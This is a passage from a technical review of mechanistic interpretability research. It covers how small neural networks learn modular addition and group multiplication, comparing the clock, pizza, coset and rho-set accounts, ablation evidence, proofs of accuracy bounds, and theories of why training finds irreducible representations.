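|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

### Why one frequency is not enough

With p = 113, neighbouring numbers on the circle are only about 3.2 degrees apart. The right answer scores 1, but the wrong answers next to it score cos(2π/113), which is only about 0.0015 lower. Choosing another frequency k doesn't help, because 113 is prime and a different k only reorders the numbers around the circle, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one.

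A network could compensate by multiplying its scores by a large number. To make the right answer 1,000 times as probable as its neighbour, it would need a factor of about 4,500. This would require large weights, which weight decay penalises.

Several frequencies work much better than one because each frequency places different wrong answers close to the right one. At k = 14, the closest wrong answers are off by 8, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. At k = 35, an answer that is off by 8 lands almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. In the example with p = 5, adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 2 gives the right answer a total of 2 and every wrong answer a total of −0.5.

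The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59. The gap of 2.41 is about 1,500 times as large as with one frequency, and multiplying the scores by about 3 is enough to make the right answer 1,000 times as probable as the best wrong one.

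McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that the number of random frequencies needed to give the right answer a comfortable lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For a modulus of 113, by their formula, six random frequencies give a lead of at least 0.6 with a probability of at least 90%. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding an embedding or more layers reduces the number so much.

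### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the embedding's 56 nonzero frequencies had a non-negligible size, and later parts of the network used five of those six. In a random embedding, any six frequencies would together have about 11% of the total squared size, or about 1.8% each.

The same five frequencies appear in the matrix that maps the neurons to the output scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce this matrix with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto these ten directions. A multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) at the expected frequency explained between 93% and 98% of the variance of each projection. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance of the output scores.

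These figures show a good fit, but the network might not use the structure that fits. The ablations, which remove or replace parts of the computation, are better evidence of what it uses. The original network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | rises by 3% |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | falls by 70% |
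| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | falls by 50% |
| Remove only the ten directions | rises to 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Some of these replacements improve the network, which suggests that the parts that don't fit the description are mostly noise.

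The algorithm also helps to explain grokking. The network fitted its training examples early, but its accuracy on other pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues tracked two *progress measures*. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output scores. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed.

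For the first 1,400 passes, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell, which means the network was memorising without the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary test loss barely moved. The network was building the algorithm during this phase. The jump came afterwards, while weight decay was removing the memorised solution. The measures depend on knowing the final frequencies, so they can explain a jump afterwards but can't predict when one will occur.

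### In what sense are the frequencies irreps?

Adding 1 to the input rotates the plane of each circle by 2πk/p, and this plane is a real irrep of Cₚ. For p = 113 there are 56 such planes and one trivial irrep, and their dimensions add up to 1 + 2 × 56 = 113.

Whether the shift acts linearly on the embeddings can be tested because the six frequencies span only twelve dimensions. The images of twelve independent embedding vectors determine a linear map on that subspace, so the other 101 vectors test whether the same map shifts each of them to the next. If all 113 vectors were linearly independent, a linear map that shifts each one to the next would always exist.

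The score cos(w(a + b − c)) is half the character of a planar irrep at the group element a + b − c, because a rotation by an angle θ has trace 2cos θ. As in Chughtai and colleagues' account, the correct answer scores highest because a character is largest where the group element acts as the identity, which here happens only when c = a + b.

The individual frequencies have no special meaning. If we relabel every number by multiplying it by a fixed nonzero number modulo 113, addition still works, and the right multiplier turns any nonzero frequency into any other. McCracken and colleagues use such relabellings to compare neurons with different frequencies. Two networks with different frequencies may therefore use the same algorithm.

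The choice of group matters much more, as *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows for networks trained to multiply modulo p. Under the Fourier transform for addition, their embeddings seem to use all frequencies, and earlier researchers had concluded that the algorithm was less interpretable. But the nonzero numbers modulo p also form a cyclic group under multiplication. Modulo 5, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, we add the exponents 3 and 2 to get 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. Under the Fourier transform for this group, the embeddings use only a few frequencies. A spread-out spectrum can therefore mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong group.

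### The pizza algorithm

Step 2 of the algorithm multiplies a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because it multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer whose attention weights are all fixed at the same value. With p = 59, this network also arranged the numbers in circles, but seemed to add them differently. They named the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*.

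The pizza algorithm starts with the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. The network then has to identify the line, regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. ReLU easily supplies absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is roughly

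|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. In the example with p = 5, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is at 216 degrees and 0.31 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 432 degrees, or 72 degrees after a full turn, so the answer is again 1. That answer scores 0.31, compared with 1 under the clock, and the next-highest answers score 0.10. The pair 3 and 3 has the same sum, but its midpoint is on the circle, so the right answer scores 1.

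Many neurons together can compute the pizza score without any single neuron computing an absolute value. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is its phase. ReLU turns this into a sum of waves, one of which is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). If each neuron's output weights are proportional to cos(wc + 2φ) and the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding the neurons' outputs largely cancels the other terms and leaves the pizza score. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each neuron in trained networks has one frequency and an output phase twice its input phase, and that the phases are evenly spread.

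### How to tell a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues used two main measurements. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how an output score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. The midpoint depends equally on both embeddings, so the two responses should be the same in a pizza. In a clock, the response to a change in one embedding depends on the other embedding, so the two responses generally differ. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It's low if the score depends mainly on that difference, as it does in a pizza.

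| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three largest circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention and compared its output scores with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The network also made the mistakes that the pizza formula predicts. If a and b are nearly opposite on a circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its angle is hard to read. Other circles can correct this because the same two numbers are usually not opposite on them.

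Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers with amounts of attention between the two extremes. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with more mostly learned the clock. In wider networks, the change from pizza to clock occurred at a higher level of attention. Some networks may mix the two, using a clock on one circle and a pizza on another.

These results cover only networks whose embeddings passed a strict test for circles. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues found lines and more complicated curves in other networks. The test probably exaggerates the variety somewhat, because it looks for a single frequency in each principal component (direction of largest variance), and a component can mix two frequencies of similar strength.

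### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas implement the same general method, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows down the answer, and together they determine it. A ReLU neuron with one frequency also narrows down the answer, because it is active only on an arc of that frequency's circle. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around its circle, so arcs from several frequencies have only the right answer in common.

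They tested this by replacing neurons with fitted sine waves in networks of one to four layers, and the networks generally kept their accuracy. That's good evidence that the neurons work with sine waves of a few frequencies. But this description fits both clocks and pizzas, so it doesn't explain the differences Zhong and colleagues measured. McCracken and colleagues describe the two as different low-level implementations of one abstract algorithm.

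Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally. They assume that the input of each first-layer neuron, before ReLU, is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If φ = φ′, this equals

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb))sin φ.

So every neuron with this frequency receives a combination of the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the neurons instead receive combinations of four numbers, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which describe a torus, the surface of a ring. In both cases, the neurons' inputs contain no products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), which the clock has to compute before the neurons.

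They then downloaded the network Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock. For the frequency they examined, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance of the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as in a pizza. They also recorded which pair (a, b) activates each neuron most strongly in hundreds of trained networks. With either kind of attention, these pairs were mostly near a = b, which suggests that the two phases nearly match. The distributions of these pairs for the two kinds of attention differed by about 0.03 or less on a standard statistical distance, while each differed by at least 0.17 from the distribution for a network that receives the two embeddings side by side.

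This shows that networks with ordinary attention use much more of the pizza algorithm than their label suggests. But the two kinds of network still differ on gradient symmetricity, the measure Zhong and colleagues had used to rule out clocks. On that measure, the same statistical distance between constant and ordinary attention was about 0.78. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the two very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with that number. They also report that a few first-layer neurons in the networks with ordinary attention depend on a + b before ReLU, and suggest that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity.

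The pizza formula alone also doesn't describe the earlier transformer with p = 113 well. If the transformer's scores followed that formula exactly, the clock formula could explain at most about 81% (8/π²) of their variance, because it replaces the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| with a constant. Nanda and colleagues measured 95%. Neurons with perfectly matching phases and no biases would produce the cosine factor, so something else, such as attention or biases, must have reduced its effect.

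However, their observation that neurons compute products of sines and cosines doesn't favour the clock, because they fitted the neurons' activations after ReLU, and ReLU creates such products from a plain sum.

### What a Fourier spectrum leaves open

The Clock and Pizza algorithms start from the same circular embeddings, so the embedding's spectrum can't distinguish them. Removing a frequency can't either, because it damages both. The spectrum shows which irreps the network uses, but to find out how the network combines a with b, we have to look at the intermediate steps or at how the scores vary with a − b.

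This also affects how much we can infer from circles in other networks. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, found that a 48-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 97 arranges its number embeddings in a ring as it starts to generalise. That supports step 1 in a much deeper network but gives little information about step 2. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) looks for step 2 in an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. The attention layer contains the separate sines and cosines of a and b, and the next layer contains their products even before it applies its nonlinear function, so that function can't have created them from a plain sum, as ReLU can in the pizza algorithm.

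Even examining a network's intermediate steps may not settle which algorithm it uses if the standard for a good explanation is too loose. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies a tiny network with three neurons in each hidden layer, trained to compute exclusive or, which is addition modulo 2. The paper tested only two candidate algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly, each in several places.

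*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) instead looks for structure that stays the same across training runs, and finds that rotations emerge in modular addition when the network groks. The clock and pizza algorithms both use rotations, so rotations may be the only part of the algorithm that separately trained networks reliably share. Even the rule of one frequency per neuron depends on the setting. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

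## What do networks learn for groups in which order matters?

In modular addition, a + b equals b + a, so the network doesn't have to track which number came first. For most groups, it does have to track the order. Suppose we swap the first two of three cards and then move the last card to the front. Doing these steps in the opposite order leaves the cards in a different arrangement.

### Why single numbers are not enough

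A one-dimensional irrep ρ assigns a number to each group element. Numbers commute, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(b)ρ(a), and ρ gives ab and ba the same value. A network that relied only on such irreps could not distinguish ab from ba. The circles of modular addition have the same limitation, because rotations of a plane about its centre also commute. This doesn't matter in a commutative group, where ab and ba are equal, but every non-commutative group also has irreps of higher dimension, whose matrices need not commute.

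The one-dimensional irreps of S₃ distinguish only even permutations from odd ones. The two-dimensional irrep represents the six permutations as symmetries of a triangle. Let a be the reflection in the horizontal axis and b the turn by 120 degrees. In the product ab, b acts first, so an arrow at angle θ goes to θ + 120 and then to −θ − 120, which is a reflection in the line at −60 degrees. The product ba sends θ to −θ and then to 120 − θ, which is a reflection in the line at 60 degrees.

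### Scoring answers by a trace

Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks multiply group elements in three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply these matrices to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score trace(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), which is the character of ρ at abc⁻¹.

The right answer, c = ab, makes abc⁻¹ the identity, so it always scores d, the dimension of ρ. No answer can score higher, because the character of g is the sum of the d eigenvalues of ρ(g), and these all have absolute value 1 since g^|G| is the identity. If ρ is *faithful*, meaning that different elements have different matrices, every other answer scores lower.

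In the triangle example, ab is a reflection. If c is one of the other two reflections, abc⁻¹ is a turn by 120 or 240 degrees, whose trace is −1. If c is the identity or a turn, abc⁻¹ is a reflection, whose trace is 0.

| Answer c | ab | The two other reflections | The identity and the two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace in the two-dimensional irrep | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sign irrep | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Twice the trace plus the sign | 5 | −1 | −1 |

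The sign irrep is not faithful and on its own leaves a three-way tie, but adding it to twice the trace increases the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 4 to 6.

### Evidence from seven groups

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: the cyclic groups C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈, the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutation groups S₅ and S₆, and A₅, the group of even permutations of five items. They used one-layer transformers and simpler networks without attention, with four random seeds for each group and architecture. Across all groups and architectures, a few irreps accounted for 93% to 100% of the variance of the embeddings and output weights.

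One network examined in detail had 128 ReLU neurons and learned multiplication in S₅, which has 120 elements, from 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. For an input pair (a, b), each neuron computes ReLU(L(a) + R(b)), where L and R are learned functions on the group. The score of an answer c is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight U(c).

S₅ has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. This network used two of them, the sign irrep and the *standard* irrep, which is the four-dimensional analogue of the triangle's plane. Together they span only 1² + 4² = 17 of the 120 dimensions of functions on the group, but they accounted for nearly all of the embeddings. Their characters explained 84.8% of the variance of the output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%.

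Chughtai and colleagues also reconstructed the matrices ρ(ab) almost perfectly from the neurons' activations. When they removed the directions for the standard irrep's ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect.

The evidence for step 2 is weaker than it looks. The experiments confirm that the activations contain the product ρ(ab), but they don't show that the neurons multiplied two matrices to get it. If a network's scores contain trace(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), however the network computes them, the experiments will give the same results. The scores are linear in the activations, so ρ(ab) must be recoverable from the activations, and removing it must ruin the answers.

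For the sign irrep, ReLU neurons can multiply by computing an absolute value. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then |s − t| = 1 − st, and two ReLU neurons can compute |s − t|. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication only for one-dimensional irreps. In the standard irrep, each entry of ρ(a)ρ(b) is a sum of four products.

The choice of irreps also varied with the random seed. Over 50 runs on S₅, networks most often learned the sign and standard irreps. They learned the other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and never the six-dimensional one. Most networks learned two irreps, but some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share a family of algorithms but not a fixed set of features, so studying one network is not enough to know what another has learned.

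### Comparing cosets instead of multiplying matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup with 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 on S₆ and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort permutations into sets of equal size, called cosets.

A subgroup H of a group G is a subset that is itself a group under the same operation. For an element g of G, the *left coset* gH is the set of all products gh with h in H, and the *right coset* Hg is the set of all products hg. The left cosets divide G into non-overlapping sets of equal size, and so do the right cosets.

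We can think of S₅ as the ways to shuffle five cards in places 1 to 5. The 24 shuffles that don't move the card in place 2 form a subgroup. Its five left cosets sort all 120 shuffles by where they move the card in place 2. Similarly, the right cosets of the subgroup that doesn't move the card in place 4 sort the shuffles by where the card that ends up in place 4 started.

Suppose we want to know whether ab moves the card from place 2 to place 4. The shuffle b acts first and moves this card to some place k. The shuffle a then fills place 4 with the card from some place m. So ab moves the card to place 4 exactly when k = m, and the network needs only one coset for each shuffle.

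A neuron can make this comparison by subtraction. If the five places have the values v = 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, and L(a) = vₘ and R(b) = −vₖ, then the sum L(a) + R(b) is zero exactly when k = m. Of the 25 combinations of k and m, 5 match, 10 give a positive sum and 10 give a negative one. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron outputs zero for the 5 matches and for 10 mismatches. A second neuron with the opposite signs gives a positive output for those 10 mismatches.

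When either neuron fires, ab does not move the card from place 2 to place 4, and the output weights lower the scores of all answers that would move it there. With neurons for all 25 pairs of places, the network can eliminate every wrong answer. Stander and colleagues found that networks often combined circuits of this kind, including some based on other subgroups. Every network also had at least two neurons for the sign, which compare the cosets of the even permutations.

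To measure how common coset neurons are, Stander and colleagues checked each neuron against all 156 subgroups of S₅ or all 1,455 subgroups of S₆. For each subgroup, they summed the neuron's variance within each coset and divided the sum by the neuron's total variance. The lowest ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2% of neurons, and below one in a million for most of those. Removing the few remaining neurons left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

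### Why a coset circuit looks like a few irreps

A function that is constant on cosets can use only some of the irreps. Suppose f is constant on the left cosets of H. We can then group the terms of its Fourier transform by coset:

F(ρ) = Σ f(g)ρ(g)P, summed over one element g from each coset, where P = Σ ρ(h), summed over all h in H.

For any vector x, applying an element of H to Px only reorders the terms of the sum, so Px is unchanged. Therefore, if the irrep has no nonzero vector that all of H leaves unchanged, then P = 0 and the irrep's component of f is zero.

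For the subgroup that fixes one card, f is determined by five numbers, one per coset. S₅ permutes these numbers, and the five-dimensional space of such functions splits into the trivial and standard irreps. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add up to zero, so the trivial part vanishes and the neuron's input from b lies entirely in the standard irrep, as does its input from a. A researcher who measured only the spectrum would see exactly what the trace algorithm predicts.

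The output scores can also look the same. If each mismatch lowers a score by the same amount, the score of c depends on how many cards c and ab move to the same place. This number is the trace of the permutation matrix for abc⁻¹, which is 1 plus the character of the standard irrep. In S₃, the right answer matches ab on all three cards, three wrong answers match it on one, and two match it on none. Subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 and −1, the trace scores in the table above.

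Stander and colleagues argue from this that their account explains most of the evidence for the trace algorithm. They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep. The trace algorithm doesn't predict that neurons are constant on cosets. Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons for different subgroups of the same type were uncorrelated.

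However, cosets don't fully explain the spectrum. S₅ has a subgroup of order 10, the symmetries of a pentagon, whose cosets allow functions that mix the two five-dimensional irreps. Neurons based on this subgroup nevertheless used only one or the other, depending on the run, and Stander and colleagues say they can't explain why.

### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. Their own account starts from a *ρ-set*, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute.

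The three vectors from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners form a ρ-set for S₃. Wu and colleagues extracted the corners of a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on S₄, and those of an icosahedron from the weights of one trained on A₅. The smallest ρ-set in the standard irrep of S₅ consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

Each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors p and q from the ρ-set, and all the neurons share one further vector r. Up to scale, the neuron's functions are

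L(a) = p·ρ(a)r, R(b) = −r·ρ(b)q and U(c) = −p·ρ(c)q.

This form explains both earlier observations. L and R are combinations of the entries of a single irrep's matrices, so they are concentrated on that irrep. R depends on b only through the vector ρ(b)q, which is the same for all b in a left coset of the subgroup that leaves q unchanged, so R is constant on those cosets. Similarly, L is constant on right cosets. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any function with both properties has this form.

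For the standard irrep of S₅, the neurons are the card-comparing neurons described earlier, where the value vₖ of place k is the dot product of r with the k-th vector. This account adds that every neuron uses the same five values, and it also determines the output weights.

The network's score for c adds up the contributions of all pairs:

−Σ (p·ρ(c)q) ReLU(p·ρ(a)r − r·ρ(b)q).

We can choose coordinates in which the matrices ρ(g) preserve dot products. Replace p by ρ(a)p and q by ρ(b⁻¹)q. This only reorders the sum, because the group permutes the ρ-set, and the score becomes

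−Σ (p·ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)q) ReLU(r·(p − q)).

The score therefore depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Changing a or b only changes which answer gets which score. Wu and colleagues call this property equivariance in both inputs, and it was not built into the architecture.

For S₃, we can check that the right answer scores highest. Pairs with p = q contribute nothing because their ReLU is zero. When c = ab, every other pair has p·q = −1/2, so none of them lowers the score. For a wrong answer, ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹) moves some q onto a different vector p. That pair's factor changes from −1/2 to 1, so its contribution is negative if its ReLU is active. If the dot products of r with the three vectors are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong ones score 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1.

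The trace algorithm would instead give the wrong answers 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1. It would still explain 80% of the variance in the actual scores, even though the network never multiplies matrices. This may be part of why two characters explained only 84.8% of the variance in the S₅ network.

The new account also explains why networks tend to learn the standard irrep of S₅ rather than the other four-dimensional one. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in its ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard irrep and 10 for the other, so the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the other.

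### From an explanation to a guarantee

A plausible explanation can pass many tests without being right. To support the coset account, Stander and colleagues had changed their networks in several ways and observed the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained on C₅₃. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the trivial one and the whole group, so its networks cannot use a coset circuit. The results were similar:

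| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on C₅₃ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both neuron inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues had considered the last result especially telling because the loss also fell sharply, but it fell on C₅₃ too. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and in a ρ-set circuit the x/2 parts cancel when we add up the neurons. Replacing ReLU(x) with |x| therefore doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of a network that already answers correctly.

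Wu and colleagues propose a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and a description of its ρ-sets, and then does the following:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. It computes by how much the right answer wins in the idealised network. Because of the equivariance, a single input pair is enough.
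3. For each input pair, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation produces an idealised network that makes mistakes or is far from the real one, so the bound falls towards zero.

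The 100 S₅ networks they tested had a true accuracy of 100%. Checking this by trying every input pair took 2.20 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the proof. Both calculations are trivial at this size, so the time saved matters only as a measure of how much the explanation simplifies the network.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
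| ρ-sets, the 55% of networks without a known deviation | 91.7% |
| Cosets | 0% |

The guarantees were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, which gives the average of 50.4%. In many of the networks at 0%, Wu and colleagues found that the vector r differed between neurons or that some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Networks with a varying r also had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that their training had got stuck in a poor solution. All the networks had neurons concentrated on single irreps and on cosets, so the researchers couldn't use either property to tell which networks they didn't understand.

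An explanation yields a good bound only if it specifies everything that could change the network's answer. In the coset account, a neuron's two inputs cancel when the cosets match. The account doesn't give the size of the inputs' sum when the cosets differ, and the network would fail if many of those sums were close to zero. It also leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the output bias, which was large in practice.

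The zero for cosets doesn't refute that explanation, because turning an informal account into a program requires choices, and Wu and colleagues admit that theirs may have been too pessimistic. A good bound rules out the possibility that an explanation fits only the examples somebody checked. It doesn't prove that the explanation is the only one, since a different description of the same weights might give an equally good bound.

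### Other groups and longer products

McCracken and colleagues have since tried to extend the coset account to modular addition. A cyclic group of prime order has no useful cosets, but a neuron with one frequency responds to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle. They call these sets *approximate cosets* and think networks probably use them for all groups. They have not tested the groups between cyclic groups of prime order, which have the least structure, and permutation groups, which have the most.

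Networks can also learn to multiply more than two elements. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the two-layer networks it studies, the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of elements, k. Deeper networks can multiply neighbouring pairs and then combine the results in the same way, which preserves the order and takes about log₂ k rounds, or three rounds for eight elements. A recurrent network can instead multiply the elements one at a time, in k steps.

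The groups so far are all finite. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies whether a transformer can learn to write the elements of an infinite group in a standard form. An infinite group has no finite multiplication table, so nobody can check an explanation on every pair of elements or sort neurons by a complete table of values, as researchers did for S₅.

Levine reports, as an empirical finding, that networks trained on group multiplication learn algorithms based on representation theory. That is fair if algorithms using ρ-sets count, but as with the clock and the pizza, the irreps in a network's weights don't determine its algorithm. Wu and colleagues could explain some networks but not others that used the same irreps. Levine lists the variation of irreps between seeds as an open problem, MAIS-05. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations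 for Group Composition* (2026) approaches this problem by analyzing training mathematically for any finite group.

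## Why does training find irreducible representations, and which ones?

Small networks that learn to multiply group elements do not have irreducible representations (irreps) built in, yet nearly every neuron ends up using just one. Mathematicians have proved that certain symmetric networks cannot have any other kind of weights, that irreps give the best solution by a particular measure, and that gradient descent leads to irreps from a random start. Only the last approach, which follows gradient descent, might tell us which irreps a given network will learn.

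### Weights that symmetry forces

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks whose output stays the same when a group shifts the input. Each input is a function x on the group. For example, x could give the brightness of n evenly spaced points on a circle, which the cyclic group Cₙ rotates.

Take a neuron with a complex weight w(g) for each group element g, and let its output be |Σ w(g)x(g)|². Two sets of weights give the same output for every x only if one is the other times a number of absolute value 1. If the output is invariant, shifting the weights doesn't change the function either, so

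w(g⁻¹h) = u(g)w(h)

for all g and h, where u(g) has absolute value 1. Shifting by two elements in turn multiplies the weights by both numbers, so u is a one-dimensional irrep. Setting h to the identity e gives w(g⁻¹) = u(g)w(e), so the weights are an irrep's values times a constant. For Cₙ, the neuron computes the squared size of one Fourier coefficient, which indeed doesn't change when the points rotate.

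The general theorem covers non-commutative groups by giving each neuron a d × d complex matrix W(g) for each element. It assumes that

- the network's output is invariant;
- shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the opposite way;
- if two settings of the weights compute the same function and have the same size at each neuron, they differ at each neuron only by a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation;
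- each neuron's weighted sum Σ x(g)W(g) can equal any d × d matrix, for a suitable x.

It follows that W(g) = W′ρ(g)†, where ρ is an irrep, † is the conjugate transpose and W′ is a fixed matrix. If the weights are also orthonormal up to a common factor, then every irrep of the group occurs exactly once, and the weights form the group Fourier transform up to the fixed matrices.

In that case we can read the group's multiplication table from the weights. For C₃, dividing each element's weights across the three neurons by those of element 0 gives the lists (1, 1, 1) for 0, (1, ω, ω²) for 1 and (1, ω², ω) for 2, where ω = e^(2πi/3). Multiplying the list for 1 by itself, entry by entry, gives (1, ω², ω), which is the list for 2, so 1 + 1 = 2. In a non-commutative group we would multiply matrices instead. Marchetti and colleagues prove that we can still recover the table if the network is only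 nearly invariant and its weights only nearly orthonormal, and they extracted the table from a trained model.

Without the third assumption, an invariant network's weights need not resemble an irrep. For example, the network that outputs Σ ReLU(x(g)) is invariant, but each of its neurons reads a single element, so its weights are nothing like an irrep. The assumption excludes this network because shifting the input only permutes its neurons' activations. The theorem also describes a network that is already invariant, without explaining how training produced it. A network that multiplies group elements can't be invariant in this sense, because its output has to change with its input.

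### The solution with the largest margin

A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the score of the right answer and the score of the best wrong answer. Larger weights give larger gaps, so margins should be compared at a fixed weight size. Margins matter because the usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the gap grows, since it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Gradient descent therefore continues to increase the gap after every training example is correct. In some simple models, this process is known to approach the largest margin possible at a fixed weight size.

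*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives circuits built from irreps in this way. According to *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026), the optimal scores in that result compare ρ(c) with ρ(a)ρ(b) for each irrep in use, as the trace algorithm does.

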